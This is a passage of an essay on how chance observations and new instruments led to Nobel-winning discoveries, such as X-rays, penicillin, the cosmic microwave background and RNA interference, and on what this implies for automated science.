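# Chance and new instruments in Nobel-winning discoveries, and what they imply for automated science

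## The question and the terms it needs

Many of the discoveries that have won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine began with an unplanned observation, and many others became possible only after someone built the right instrument. In 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with electrical discharges in a glass tube when he noticed a glow he could not explain. He won the first physics prize for discovering the X-rays that caused it. Theorists proposed a particle called the Higgs boson in the 1960s, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did not detect it until 2012. Software can now read scientific papers in bulk, propose hypotheses and run long calculations with little human help. If great discoveries so often came from accidents and new instruments, what could a machine that only reads, reasons and computes discover?

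Any answer depends partly on definitions, because writers on discovery have used the word "serendipity" for quite different things.

### Serendipity

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754, which appears in The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016). A link he had just found between two families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms reminded him of a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip (Ceylon, now Sri Lanka). The princes kept making discoveries, "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". One of them worked out that a mule (a camel in the tale itself, according to Word Histories (2017)) blind in the right eye had lately passed along the road, because something had eaten the grass only on the left side, where it was poorer. Walpole added that finding a thing you are looking for does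 not count as serendipity.

The sociologist Robert Merton brought the word "serendipity" into social science. Foster and Ellis (2014), in *Serendipity and its study*, trace his usage from a 1945 footnote to a fuller definition in 1948, in which a researcher meets an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" and builds or extends a theory because of it. Unanticipated means that a test of one hypothesis produces an observation that bears on another theory. Anomalous means that the observation conflicts with accepted theory or established facts. Strategic means that the observation has implications for general theory, which somebody has to recognize. In private notes, Merton also judged Walpole's restriction too tight, since researchers can find by accident the very thing they were looking for.

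Yaqub (2017) brought those notes to light in *Serendipity*. He spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 examples, eight of which he later dropped. He sorted the rest by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and by what kind of problem the discovery solved. This gave him four types, which he named after Walpole, Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

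A Walpolian discovery solves a different problem from the one under study. In 1897 Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation when he found that cell-free yeast extract still turned sugar into alcohol. In a Mertonian discovery, the researcher solves the original problem by an unplanned route. John Cade suspected in 1948 that abnormal uric acid metabolism caused mania. He injected uric acid as a lithium salt and saw dramatic improvement, but the improvement came from the lithium, not the uric acid. A Bushian discovery comes from research with no particular target and meets a need that already exists. Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which he traced to an overboiled beaker containing what became the sweetener saccharin. A Stephanian discovery is made before the problem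 it solves has arisen. The chemist Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903 and saw that the broken pieces held together because a dried film of cellulose nitrate lined the glass. According to Pievani's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, he put the flask in a cupboard and took it out again when cars had created a demand for safety glass.

The types are less distinct than this suggests. Yaqub required only that each story be plausible and did not check it against the historical record. He also shows how the label can change with the period one looks at. Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and discovered how to do it. The discovery looks like aimless luck only if one leaves out those ten years. Fahlberg's open-ended research looks more targeted once one knows that a sugar import company paid for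 it. The most useful definition is therefore a wide one that covers both Walpole's case and Merton's: serendipity is finding something valuable that nobody was seeking, or finding by an unplanned route what someone was seeking. Estimates of how often serendipity occurs vary considerably with the definition used.

Yaqub looked for causes as well as types, and four causes recur in his examples: a theory definite enough to make an odd result stand out, an observer with the right habits or equipment, an error or spill, and a network of people who can together make sense of what one of them saw. He thinks each is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be enough alone. A quick statistical test found no sign that particular causes go with particular types (chi-squared 10.82, p = 0.28), but the data were unverified anecdotes, so the result is far from conclusive.

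### The accident and the person who notices it

A reviewer in American Scientist observed that some scientists have used Walpole's word, serendipity, for a feature of the situation and others for a personal capacity. The distinction matters for automated science because a machine might have one without the other. It could produce a strange result and dismiss it as noise, or it could be excellent at spotting strange results but never encounter one.

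History has many accidents whose importance most witnesses missed. According to Yaqub, about 500 people attended the 1912 lecture at which William Ramsay passed electricity through his newly discovered gases to show their colours, but only Georges Claude realised that the glow could be used in a commercial lamp. A master's student named Scott reported that a secretion from the pancreas controlled sugar metabolism. His supervisor dismissed the observation, edited the article before publication, and years later wrote to accept much of the blame.

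Recognizing serendipity also takes longer than the anecdotes suggest. Copeland (2019), in *On serendipity in science*, argues that people can call a discovery serendipitous only in hindsight, once it has produced something valuable. One of her cases is Cade, who noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic. This observation became the start of a discovery only when trials in patients showed that lithium treated mania. If she is right, neither a researcher nor a machine can detect serendipity as it happens. They can detect an oddity, and then have to decide whether to spend time on it, even though most oddities lead nowhere.

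A sceptic will object that all these discoveries would have been made eventually. If so, chance affects only their timing, and a machine might make the same discoveries through planned research. Pievani takes this objection seriously and grants that Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection separately. He replies that nobody can rerun history to check, and that hindsight makes chance events look inevitable. That seems correct, but it shows only that the objection is unproven, not that it is wrong.

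### Instruments, techniques and measurements

An instrument is a physical device, such as a microscope or a particle detector, that detects, measures or manipulates something. A technique is a repeatable procedure, such as copying DNA or running a statistical test, for producing or analysing evidence. The word "tool" covers both. The difference matters because software can carry out some techniques by itself, and perhaps devise new ones, but somebody has to build an instrument.

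An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the observer or the accepted theory expected. A new measurement is data that did not exist before and had to come from the physical world. The need for a new measurement can be easy to miss, as it was with Fahlberg's saccharin. He had already made the same compound by another method but had no reason to taste it. His earlier notes presumably described the substance well enough for a chemist of the day, but rereading them would not have revealed that it was sweet.

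Accidents and instruments often contribute to the same discovery, but they are separate factors. Finding the Higgs boson took an enormous instrument but no luck of this kind, because physicists organised the whole search around the prediction that it existed. The cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, is harder to classify. The physicist George Gamow predicted it about two decades before Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked it up as unexplained noise, and Yaqub counts their discovery as serendipitous because they did not know of the prediction. Serendipity in this sense depends on what the observer already knows. A machine with access to Gamow's work might have recognised the noise at once, but it would still have needed an antenna sensitive enough to receive it.

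### What the prizes select

Much of the evidence about accidents and instruments comes from Nobel Prizes, so how the committees choose work affects what that evidence can show. Alfred Nobel's will, included in the Nobel Foundation's statutes, provides prizes for the most important "discovery or invention" in physics, the most important chemical "discovery or improvement", and the most important "discovery" in physiology or medicine. A new tool can therefore win in its own right, and a prize-winning discovery of that kind is called a method discovery here. The medicine clause does not mention inventions, but work that leads to a new technique can still win. According to the announcement, *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2026), Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won for discoveries leading to optogenetics, a method of switching individual nerve cells on or off in a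 living brain. Under the criteria in *Nomination and selection of medicine laureates*, the medicine prize is for discoveries that changed a scientific paradigm, not for a distinguished career.

At most three people can share a prize, and work by someone who has since died is ineligible. According to Science News Explores' *The Nobel Prize*, nobody won for anaesthesia, which transformed surgery, because the committee could not identify the three people who had contributed most. The three-person limit probably also leaves some of the work that goes into instruments unrecognised. The 2013 physics prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists, Peter Higgs and François Englert, and the thousands of people who built and ran the collider and its detectors could not have shared it.

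The wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) report in *The Nobel Prize delay* that the share of prizes awarded within ten years of the discovery fell between the period before 1940 and the period after 1985, from about 61% to 15% in physics, 48% to 18% in chemistry and 45% to 9% in medicine. They suspect that the wait has grown because breakthroughs in fundamental science have become rarer. A growing queue of deserving older work would produce the same delay, but they reject that explanation largely on their own judgement that there are no recent advances on the scale of relativity.

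The average delay between research and prize over the whole record depends on where the count starts. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* counts from the earliest key research and finds a delay of about 20 years in each field. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) counts from the prize-winning paper and finds means of 18.2 years in physics, 16.0 in chemistry and 16.7 in medicine. The papers in the second dataset were published, on average, in 1954 for physics and 1958 for the other two fields. Few laboratories had a computer then, so prize histories probably understate what computation can contribute now.

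Nobel prizes also cluster by subject. Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack (2020), in *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields*, divided science into 114 domains and mapped the key paper of each science laureate from 1995 to 2017. Only 36 domains had a prize, and five of them (particle physics, cell biology, atomic physics, neuroscience and molecular chemistry) accounted for just over half of the prizes. The median prize-winning paper had fewer citations than 435 other items published within a year of it. Other science awards are also spread unevenly. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The missing Nobels*, ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that physics, the life sciences and mathematics were heavily recognised relative to their size, while computer science and engineering were among the neglected fields.

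The most serious bias is that the sample contains only successes. It leaves out the contaminated dishes that led to nothing and the planned ten-year searches that failed. Winners' histories can therefore show that accidents preceded great discoveries, but not how likely an accident or a new instrument is to lead to one.

Even the accounts of successful discoveries are unreliable. Scientific papers leave out the dead ends, and Richard Feynman used his Nobel lecture to describe a sequence of events that he said he could not publish in regular journals. Yaqub says researchers may play down luck for fear of seeming less competent. Anecdotes can also exaggerate luck. Merton wrote reminders in his margins to check whether good ones were true, but he never managed to check most of them. The Nobel committees keep their deliberations closed for at least 50 years, so historians cannot readily consult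 them.

### What a discovery may require

A discovery may require existing texts, existing data, computation or simulation, new measurements, or some mixture of these. Existing texts are enough when the necessary facts are in print but nobody has put them together. Existing data are enough when someone has made the measurements, perhaps for another purpose, but nobody has noticed a pattern in them. Simulation means computing what a system would do, from equations or a trained model, without observing it. Syukuro Manabe, who modelled in the 1960s how gases move through a column of air, shared the 2021 physics prize for work of this sort. New measurements are necessary when no record contains the answer and nobody can calculate it reliably.

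Later sections sort discoveries by which of these four requirements was still missing just before the discovery. Almost every scientist reads and calculates, so listing everything a discovery required would do little to separate the cases. The answer depends on the date, because a new measurement becomes existing data for later scientists.

It also helps to distinguish what someone needed to have an idea from what others needed to accept it. Higgs and Englert made their prediction with known physics and mathematics, but received the prize about half a century later, the year after CERN detected the particle. The Nobel statutes allow a prize only for work whose outstanding importance has emerged "by experience or expert scrutiny", and in physics that has often meant waiting for an experiment. A machine that only reasons could have such an idea first and still depend on other people's detectors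 to find out whether it was true.

### Three kinds of machine

Automated discovery is research in which a machine does some or all of the work of choosing questions, forming hypotheses, testing them and interpreting the results. A forecast that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery is hard to assess unless the forecaster specifies what access the AI will have to the physical world.

A machine with no laboratory has texts, data and computation. It can still come across an anomaly in a stored dataset or a contradiction between two papers, but only in what somebody has already recorded.

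A machine that directs human experimenters can have them take new measurements. It may also benefit from what they happen to see, provided they mention it. In a story Yaqub repeats, a technician noticed flies gathering around the urine of animals without a pancreas. The urine was full of sugar, which pointed towards the cause of diabetes. No protocol would have included counting flies, so whether such an observation reached the machine would depend on the staff's habits and on what kinds of results the software accepts.

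In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, with little or no human action between rounds. The system takes measurements very consistently, using whatever sensors its builders installed. The biologist Max Delbrück described a drawback of such consistency when he recommended "limited sloppiness". Many careful researchers had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet radiation, but they always worked in the same light and so missed that daylight drastically changes the result. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco discovered the effect because they put their plates sometimes near the window and sometimes away from it. A robot could vary the lighting at random and log every change, probably better than either man did, but only if someone had thought to include lighting as a variable.

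## Prize-winning discoveries that began with an unexpected observation

Accounts of luck in science often cite the same few discoveries, including X-rays, penicillin, the cosmic microwave background, plastics that conduct electricity, the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and RNA interference, a process by which cells silence their own genes. These six won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2006. All of them involved a result that somebody did not expect, but they differ in how much of the answer had already been published. One way to compare them is to ask how much of each discovery someone could have worked out, without using any apparatus, after reading everything published up to the day before.

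### X-rays

In November 1895 Röntgen was studying cathode rays, streams of electrons that cross a nearly airless glass tube under high voltage. He had wrapped the tube in close-fitting black paper and darkened the room. A sheet of paper coated with barium platinocyanide, which glows when certain rays strike it, lit up anyway. He reported in *On a New Kind of Rays* that he could still see the glow with the sheet two metres from the tube, much farther than cathode rays travel through air.

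It is unclear how far Röntgen's discovery of the glow was an accident, though in popular versions he stumbles on it. Glasser describes a room darkened expressly to make faint light visible, which suggests that Röntgen was looking for some kind of glow, even if not this one. Röntgen did not mention in his paper what he was looking for. He never gave a Nobel lecture, and he left instructions to destroy most of his papers.

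The seven weeks after the first sighting are better documented. Röntgen put one object after another between the tube and the screen. The rays passed through a book of a thousand pages, two packs of cards and thick blocks of wood, but 1.5 millimetres of lead stopped nearly all of them. When he held up his hand, the bones cast a darker shadow than the flesh. He repeated many of these observations with photographic plates, which guarded against mistakes of the eye. Magnets bend cathode rays, but even very strong magnets did not bend the new rays. When he used a magnet to move the spot where the cathode rays hit the glass, the source of the new rays moved with it. He concluded that the new rays were different from cathode rays, which produced them on striking the glass. He guessed wrongly that they were longitudinal waves in the ether. Physicists began to settle the matter only in 1912, when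 Max von Laue and his colleagues showed that crystals scatter X-rays as they would very short light waves.

Other people had made X-rays without knowing it for years before Röntgen discovered them. According to Brewminate's *Full Exposure*, a popular history, Johann Hittorf produced them in 1869 while watching cathode rays light up the glass of his tube. In Philadelphia in 1890, Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings found the shadows of two discs on a photographic plate that had lain near a working tube. They could not explain the picture and filed it away until they heard of Röntgen's discovery.

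In early November 1895, a reader of the published research would have found almost nothing to suggest that X-rays existed. No accepted theory required them, and a fogged photographic plate looked like a faulty one. The tubes, screens and plates were ordinary equipment, so the reader could have proposed putting a screen well beyond the range of cathode rays, but without the observation itself would have had no particular reason to do so.

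### Penicillin

In 1928, Alexander Fleming was studying variants of staphylococcus, a common cause of infected wounds, at St Mary's Hospital in London. He kept his culture plates on the bench and opened them from time to time, which let in microbes from the air. Fleming (1929) reported in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* that a mould had grown on one plate and that the staphylococcus colonies around it had turned transparent and were dissolving. A laboratory that threw out contaminated plates without looking at them would have missed the discovery. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) said he had made the observation by chance while working on a problem that had nothing to do with moulds or antiseptics.

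Fleming's interest in the accidentally contaminated plate grew out of his earlier work. In 1922 he had described lysozyme, a substance in tears and egg white that dissolves some bacteria, and he used much the same technique to test the mould. He had also worked on antiseptics since the First World War. In a 1924 experiment, he put a few staphylococci into human blood, where the white cells killed about 95 per cent of them. When he added the antiseptic phenol, all of them survived because the phenol had disabled the white cells. Every other antibacterial chemical he tried had the same fault at some concentration. Penicillin's lack of this effect persuaded him that it might one day treat infections. Liljestrand (1945), in *Award ceremony speech*, made the broader claim that Fleming was always looking for new substances that inhibited bacteria.

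Fleming grew the mould in broth and found that the broth stopped staphylococci from growing even when he diluted it 500 to 800 times. He tried several other kinds of mould, including eight strains of *Penicillium*. Only one strain worked, and it looked identical to the one from the contaminated plate. A rabbit and a mouse tolerated injections of the broth.

Contrary to legend, scientists had seen moulds stop bacteria decades before Fleming did. *Early descriptions of antibiosis* (Foster and Raoult) quotes the Manchester physician William Roberts, who wrote in 1874 that he could hardly get bacteria to grow in liquid where *Penicillium* was flourishing. In October 1875 the physicist John Tyndall exposed 100 tubes of hay, turnip and beef infusion to the air. Wherever the mould formed a thick layer, the bacteria beneath it died or went dormant and sank. The biologist Thomas Huxley saw the effect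 the same year and found that lack of oxygen did not explain it, but he told only Tyndall, according to *A Microscopic Incident in a Monumental Struggle* (Friday, 1974). Louis Pasteur and Jules Joubert reported in 1877 that airborne bacteria could destroy anthrax bacilli in culture, and Pasteur saw that this might lead to treatments. *André Gratia, a little known pioneer of the history of antibiotics* (Fioravanti) credits a Belgian group with seeing a mould hold back bacteria four years before Fleming. Fleming himself said that an observant bacteriologist could hardly go a week without seeing one microbe suppress another. He thought this had held back research on antibiotics, because the effect was too familiar for anyone to investigate.

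Contrary to a second legend, the French medical student Ernest Duchesne very probably did not discover penicillin in 1897. Shama (2016) examined the claim in *La moisissure et la bactérie* and concluded that Duchesne's mould very probably did not make the drug. Botanists of the time called almost any green mould *Penicillium glaucum*, so the name in his thesis is weak evidence of the species. In Atlas of Science's *Is that Penicillin or Pénicilline?*, Shama adds that only eight of some 350 known species of *Penicillium* produce penicillin. Duchesne also used his cultures to save infected guinea pigs, whereas penicillin kills guinea pigs. The species that Roberts and Tyndall observed are uncertain too. Nineteenth-century researchers had established that moulds can suppress bacteria, but they had not identified a substance that was both powerful and harmless to people.

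Fleming could not purify penicillin. He explained that he and his colleagues were bacteriologists, not chemists, and that penicillin broke down easily. The biochemist Harold Raistrick and two colleagues also failed to purify it in the early 1930s. According to Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, cured eye infections in newborn babies with it in 1930, but little came of this. *The Discovery of Penicillin* relates that Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked, but for about a decade nobody turned it into a drug.

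In 1938 Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, and the pathologist Howard Florey decided to study natural antibacterial substances. Chain read the published reports of microbes suppressing one another and picked penicillin as the most promising substance. Their colleague Norman Heatley devised a quick way to measure how much penicillin a fluid contained. To purify the drug, the team shook the acidified broth with an organic solvent, which took up the penicillin, and then extracted it into nearly neutral water, leaving many impurities behind. They worked in the cold because penicillin broke down easily. On 25 May 1940 they gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them. The treated mice lived and the others died. *Further Observations on Penicillin* (Abraham, Chain and colleagues, 1941) described the first treatments of patients. According to Liljestrand, the early product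 had at most about 50 units of activity per milligram, against 1,650 for pure penicillin, so it was at most about 3 per cent pure.

Florey (1945), in *Penicillin*, attributed the ten-year delay in developing penicillin to chemistry. He said biologists had described antagonism between microbes very well, but until 1940 most of the chemical work was poor or nobody attempted it. Yet he also recalled the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi telling him in 1929 that existing methods could extract any natural substance, provided there was a quick test for it. If Szent-Györgyi was right, the technique was largely available in the year Fleming published, and teams that combined chemists with bacteriologists were scarcer. Fleming also mentions that the success of the sulphonamide drugs in the 1930s convinced doctors that a chemical could cure a bacterial infection.

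A well-read person in the summer of 1928 could have proposed searching moulds for medicines, and Florey says that many authors had suggested something similar. Reading could not have shown which mould to use or that its product was safe, because nobody had run those tests. A planned search might eventually have supplied the answer. In the 1930s René Dubos searched soil organisms for antibacterial substances and found one, though it was too toxic to inject, and similar searches led to streptomycin. Fleming's 1929 paper described the mould, the strength of the broth and its low toxicity. Any reader could have picked it out nine years before Chain did, but would still have needed a laboratory to purify the drug.

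### The cosmic microwave background

Penzias and Wilson wanted to measure faint radio waves from the halo around our galaxy. At Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, they used a horn-shaped antenna, about six metres across, built for satellite communication. Radio astronomers usually compared one patch of sky with another, which cancels out any signal that is the same everywhere. The halo surrounds us, so Penzias and Wilson needed an absolute measurement. They compared the sky with a reference source that Penzias built and cooled with liquid helium.

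Penzias and Wilson first checked their equipment in 1964 at a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, where they expected almost no signal from the Milky Way's halo. Engineers express radio noise as a temperature. *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s* (1965) reported 6.7 degrees above absolute zero with the antenna pointing straight up. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 degrees and the antenna for about 0.9, leaving 3.5 degrees, give or take one, that they could not explain.

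Penzias and Wilson spent months trying to get rid of the excess noise in their antenna. Pointing it towards New York City made no difference, which ruled out the city as the source. The noise did not change with the seasons, which counted against a source in the solar system. They also taped over the antenna's metal joints, removed a pair of pigeons that had nested in the horn, and cleaned off the droppings. Removing the pigeons barely changed the reading.

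Penzias learned of a possible explanation for the radiation he and Wilson had detected when another astronomer told him by telephone about a Princeton group led by Robert Dicke. The group expected the hot early universe to have left radiation behind and was already building a receiver to look for it, less than an hour's drive away. The two teams published side by side in 1965, and Penzias and Wilson limited their paper to the measurement. The identification depended on further tests, because radiation from a hot early universe should have a particular spectrum. The Princeton group measured a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero at a second wavelength, which was consistent with that spectrum. In 1990 the COBE satellite team published a spectrum that fitted the prediction almost perfectly.

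Three other clues were in print besides Gamow's prediction. His colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had estimated in 1948 that the leftover radiation should now be at about 5 degrees. In 1941, Andrew McKellar had worked out from starlight passing through cyanogen gas in space that something was keeping the gas at about 2.3 degrees. Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had used the same horn antenna in 1961 and found about 3 degrees more noise than he could account for, but the excess was within his margin of error and he did not pursue it.

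The Soviet physicists Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov came very close to recognizing the evidence in 1964. They argued that radiation left over from the Big Bang should be detectable, named the Bell antenna as the best instrument for finding it, and looked up Ohm's report. According to Penzias's Nobel lecture, they misread a figure in the report that included noise from the atmosphere, and took Ohm's result as evidence against the radiation. A more careful reader could therefore have made a good case for the microwave background in 1964 from Alpher and Herman's theory, McKellar's work on interstellar gas and the excess noise Ohm reported. That case would not have been proof, because Ohm's measurement uncertainties were too large and somebody still had to measure the radiation's spectrum.

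### Conducting polymers

Hideki Shirakawa was studying how acetylene molecules join into long chains. The product, polyacetylene, was normally a black powder that would not dissolve or melt, so chemists could do little with it. In 1967 a visiting researcher in his Tokyo laboratory used about a thousand times too much catalyst and got ragged pieces of shiny film. Shirakawa later suggested that he might have written the wrong unit in the instructions, or that the visitor might have misread them. He worked out why the extra catalyst produced a film and learned to make good films on purpose.

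The film was a poor conductor, so it is wrong to describe this, as people sometimes do, as the accidental discovery of plastics that conduct like metals. Nine years passed before anyone found out how to make the film conduct well. The chemist Alan MacDiarmid saw the silvery film on a visit to Japan, when he and Shirakawa talked over tea after a lecture. MacDiarmid and the physicist Alan Heeger, both at the University of Pennsylvania, were studying a golden crystal of sulphur and nitrogen that conducted well, and they had found that bromine made it conduct better. Shirakawa joined them in 1976. In November of that year, he and Chwan Chiang, who worked with Heeger, exposed a polyacetylene film to bromine while measuring its conductivity, and it became about ten million times more conductive.

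That experiment was deliberate, though no one expected so large an effect. The halogen takes electrons from the polymer chain and leaves behind charges that can move along it. Shirakawa had earlier treated films with halogens in Tokyo and seen their infrared absorption change dramatically, but he did not measure their conductivity then because he was interested in the chemistry.

Earlier papers had also reported conducting plastics. In 1963 Donald Weiss and his colleagues in Australia reported that another polymer, polypyrrole, conducted well when it contained iodine. In 1968 Donald Berets and Dorian Smith showed that certain gases greatly increased the conductivity of pressed polyacetylene powder. Shirakawa had published his method of making polyacetylene film, so a reader of both papers in 1976 could have proposed exposing the film to iodine or bromine. The reader could not have known that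 the conductivity would increase ten-million-fold, but could have found out in an afternoon with a film, some bromine and a meter. Nothing in print, however, gave a reason to use a thousand times the normal amount of catalyst, as happened by accident in 1967, although a chemist who varied the concentration over a wide enough range would have made the film.

### *Helicobacter pylori*

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, was doing routine work when he noticed curved bacteria on an inflamed sample of stomach lining. Most doctors believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and they blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Warren used a silver stain that made the bacteria stand out under an ordinary microscope, and over the next two years he found them in many more patients, usually together with inflammation. He also had small, fresh samples taken with flexible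 endoscopes, tubes that a doctor passes down the throat. Earlier pathologists had mostly seen stomachs that had decayed after death or been through surgery.

Barry Marshall, a trainee physician looking for a research project, joined Warren in 1981. They took samples from 100 consecutive patients and tried to grow the bacteria. The first thirty or so cultures failed because the bacteria grew slowly and the laboratory discarded the plates after two days, as it did with ordinary bacteria. Over the Easter holiday of 1982, staff left some plates in the incubator for several extra days, and colonies appeared. In 1984 Marshall and Warren reported curved bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients, including all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine.

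The bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged, so the correlation did not show that they caused the damage. After failing to infect pigs, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984. He became ill, and a stomach sample showed bacteria and inflammation that had not been there before. He had gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and not the ulcer that many retellings describe. Stronger evidence that the bacteria caused ulcers came from a trial that Marshall, Warren and their colleagues published in 1988. Ulcers came back within a year in 84 per cent of the patients who still had the bacteria after treatment and in 21 per cent of those who no longer had them.

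Pathologists had been seeing spiral bacteria in stomachs for almost a century. Giulio Bizzozero described them in dogs in 1893, and A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron found them in about a third of the human stomachs they examined in 1940. In 1954, Eddy Palmer looked at more than a thousand samples, found no spiral bacteria, and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination after death. His study was the largest, but it was wrong, perhaps because he did not use a silver stain. In Greece, John Lykoudis had been treating ulcer patients with antibiotics since the late 1950s, but he could not publish his results in a leading journal.

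A reader in 1979 could have drawn from these reports the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, but Palmer's thousand negative samples would have counted against it. Resolving the conflict required fresh tissue, a suitable stain and a trial in which some patients lost the bacteria and others did not, so reading alone would not have been enough. The longer incubation over the Easter holiday probably saved months, but Warren had seen the bacteria three years earlier, and somebody would presumably have tried incubating the cultures for longer eventually.

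### RNA interference

Cells copy a gene into a strand of messenger RNA and use it as instructions for making a protein. In the 1980s and 1990s, biologists tried to switch genes off by adding "antisense" RNA, a complementary strand that they expected to stick to the messenger RNA and block it. In 1995, Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues did this in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. As a control, they also injected "sense" RNA, which has the same sequence as the messenger RNA and should have had nothing to stick to, but it silenced the gene just as well.

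Andrew Fire and Craig Mello set out to explain this. Mello's laboratory had also found that the silencing spread through the worm's body and passed to its offspring, which a simple blocking strand should not have done. Fire suspected an impurity. The usual way of making RNA in a test tube leaves traces of the opposite strand, so every sample, including the controls, might have contained some double-stranded RNA. The team purified the two strands of RNA for a gene called *unc-22*, whose loss makes worms twitch, and injected them separately and together. Each strand alone had little effect, but the two together made the worms twitch strongly. A few molecules per cell were enough, so the RNA could not be working by blocking messenger RNAs one for one. Fire, Mello and their colleagues published the result in 1998, and Fire and Mello won the prize only eight years later.

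Plant scientists had encountered the same process earlier. In 1990 Carolyn Napoli, Christine Lemieux and Richard Jorgensen tried to make petunias a deeper purple by adding an extra copy of a pigment gene, and 42 per cent of the altered plants produced flowers that were white or had pale patches. The researchers published the result and named the effect "co-suppression", but could not explain it.

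Of these discoveries, RNA interference is the one where reading the existing literature would have helped most. The failed control, the white petunias and the known impurities in laboratory RNA were all in print by 1997, and together they might have suggested double-stranded RNA to somebody who knew all three literatures. Peter Waterhouse and his colleagues in Australia came to a similar conclusion from work on plants in the same year as Fire and Mello, which suggests that the idea was within reach. Testing it required an injection experiment that many worm laboratories could have done within weeks. Other researchers had made the unexpected observation, and Fire and Mello's own experiment was a planned test of a hypothesis.

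### The limits of hand-picked cases

Reading alone could not have established the result in any of the six cases, but it could have narrowed the search considerably in all of them except X-rays. This is suggestive, but we cannot infer from six cases how often great discoveries follow this pattern, because writers retell these stories precisely for their accidents. We also cannot tell from them whether new tools explain such accidents, which would require counts of many discoveries.

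Some of the best-known details also rest on memory. *The Discovery of Penicillin* says that Fleming had just returned from holiday and noticed the plate while chatting to a colleague, but his 1929 paper mentions neither the holiday nor the colleague. In a biography reposted by Electric Scotland, the colleague, Merlin Pryce, recalls that Fleming acted at once where others would have been surprised and then forgotten. His account may well be true, but he gave it after Fleming had become world-famous. Shirakawa could only guess how the mistake with the catalyst happened.

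Histories of prize-winning discoveries leave out the accidents that led nowhere, and penicillin gives a rough idea of how many there were. If Fleming was right that bacteriologists saw one microbe suppress another nearly every week, they must have seen it many thousands of times before 1928. Florey knew of hundreds of organisms that produced antibacterial substances, but nearly all the substances chemists had extracted were too toxic to use as drugs, so most people who ignored the effect did not miss a usable drug.

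Hindsight also makes the earlier witnesses look more careless than they were. Historians look for forerunners only after a discovery is famous, and they can find too many, as happened with Duchesne. Ohm had good reason not to pursue an excess smaller than his margin of error. The imaginary reader also benefits from hindsight. The three relevant papers on the microwave background are easy to pick out now, but in 1964 they were among a great many others, from different fields, that pointed to no particular discovery.

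## Prize-winning discoveries that depended on a new instrument or technique

Röntgen, Fleming and Warren made their discoveries with equipment that many other laboratories already had. Other prize-winning discoveries were impossible, even for an observant scientist, until someone built a new instrument or developed a new technique. Five such tools are X-ray diffraction, cryo-electron microscopy, the polymerase chain reaction, the LIGO gravitational-wave detector and the adhesive tape that physicists used to isolate graphene. They differ enormously in cost and in how long they took to produce a major result, and also in whether anyone knew beforehand what they would reveal.

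### X-ray diffraction

In early 1912 physicists still disagreed about whether X-rays were waves or particles. The British physicist William Henry Bragg, for example, thought they were particles. A wave spreads out when it passes through a slit about as narrow as its wavelength. In 1899 Hermann Haga and Cornelis Wind sent X-rays through a tapering slit and saw a slight blur at the narrow end. Arnold Sommerfeld, a theorist in Munich, calculated from the blur that an X-ray pulse was about 0.1 nanometres wide, roughly the size of an atom. Nobody could make a slit that narrow, and the blur was too faint to settle the matter.

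Laue, who worked in Sommerfeld's institute, thought of using a crystal instead of a slit. The historian Michael Eckert reconstructs the episode in *Disputed discovery* (2011). Early in 1912, a doctoral student, Paul Ewald, was telling Laue about his thesis on light in crystals when Laue asked how far apart the particles in a crystal were. Ewald guessed 1/500 or 1/1000 of the wavelength of visible light. That spacing was only about ten times the estimated width of an X-ray pulse, so the regular rows of atoms might scatter X-rays into a pattern, as a finely ruled grating does with light.

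The experiment Laue proposed was the right one, but his reasoning was wrong. He expected the atoms in the crystal to emit X-rays of their own, which would form the pattern. Atoms that emit independently are not in step with one another, so he had no good reason to expect a pattern. Sommerfeld was reluctant to lend his assistant, Walter Friedrich, for the work, but Friedrich and Paul Knipping began in April 1912 with a crystal of copper sulphate. Friedrich later recalled that they had first placed the photographic plates out of the path of the main beam and recorded very little. They saw clear spots when they put a plate behind the crystal. The physicist Abram Ioffe claimed that Knipping had moved the plate only to get something on it. Laue said in his Nobel lecture that the plate behind the crystal had shown the spots from the outset. There are no surviving letters or notebooks to settle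 which account is right.

Bragg's son Lawrence explained the spots that November. He treated the crystal as a stack of parallel layers of atoms a distance *d* apart. When X-rays strike the layers at an angle θ, the rays reflected from one layer travel 2*d* sin θ farther than those reflected from the layer above. The reflections reinforce each other only if this extra distance is a whole number *n* of wavelengths λ, so *n*λ = 2*d* sin θ. Anyone who knows the wavelength can therefore measure the angles and calculate the spacing of the atoms. By the summer of 1913 father and son had worked out the structure of diamond.

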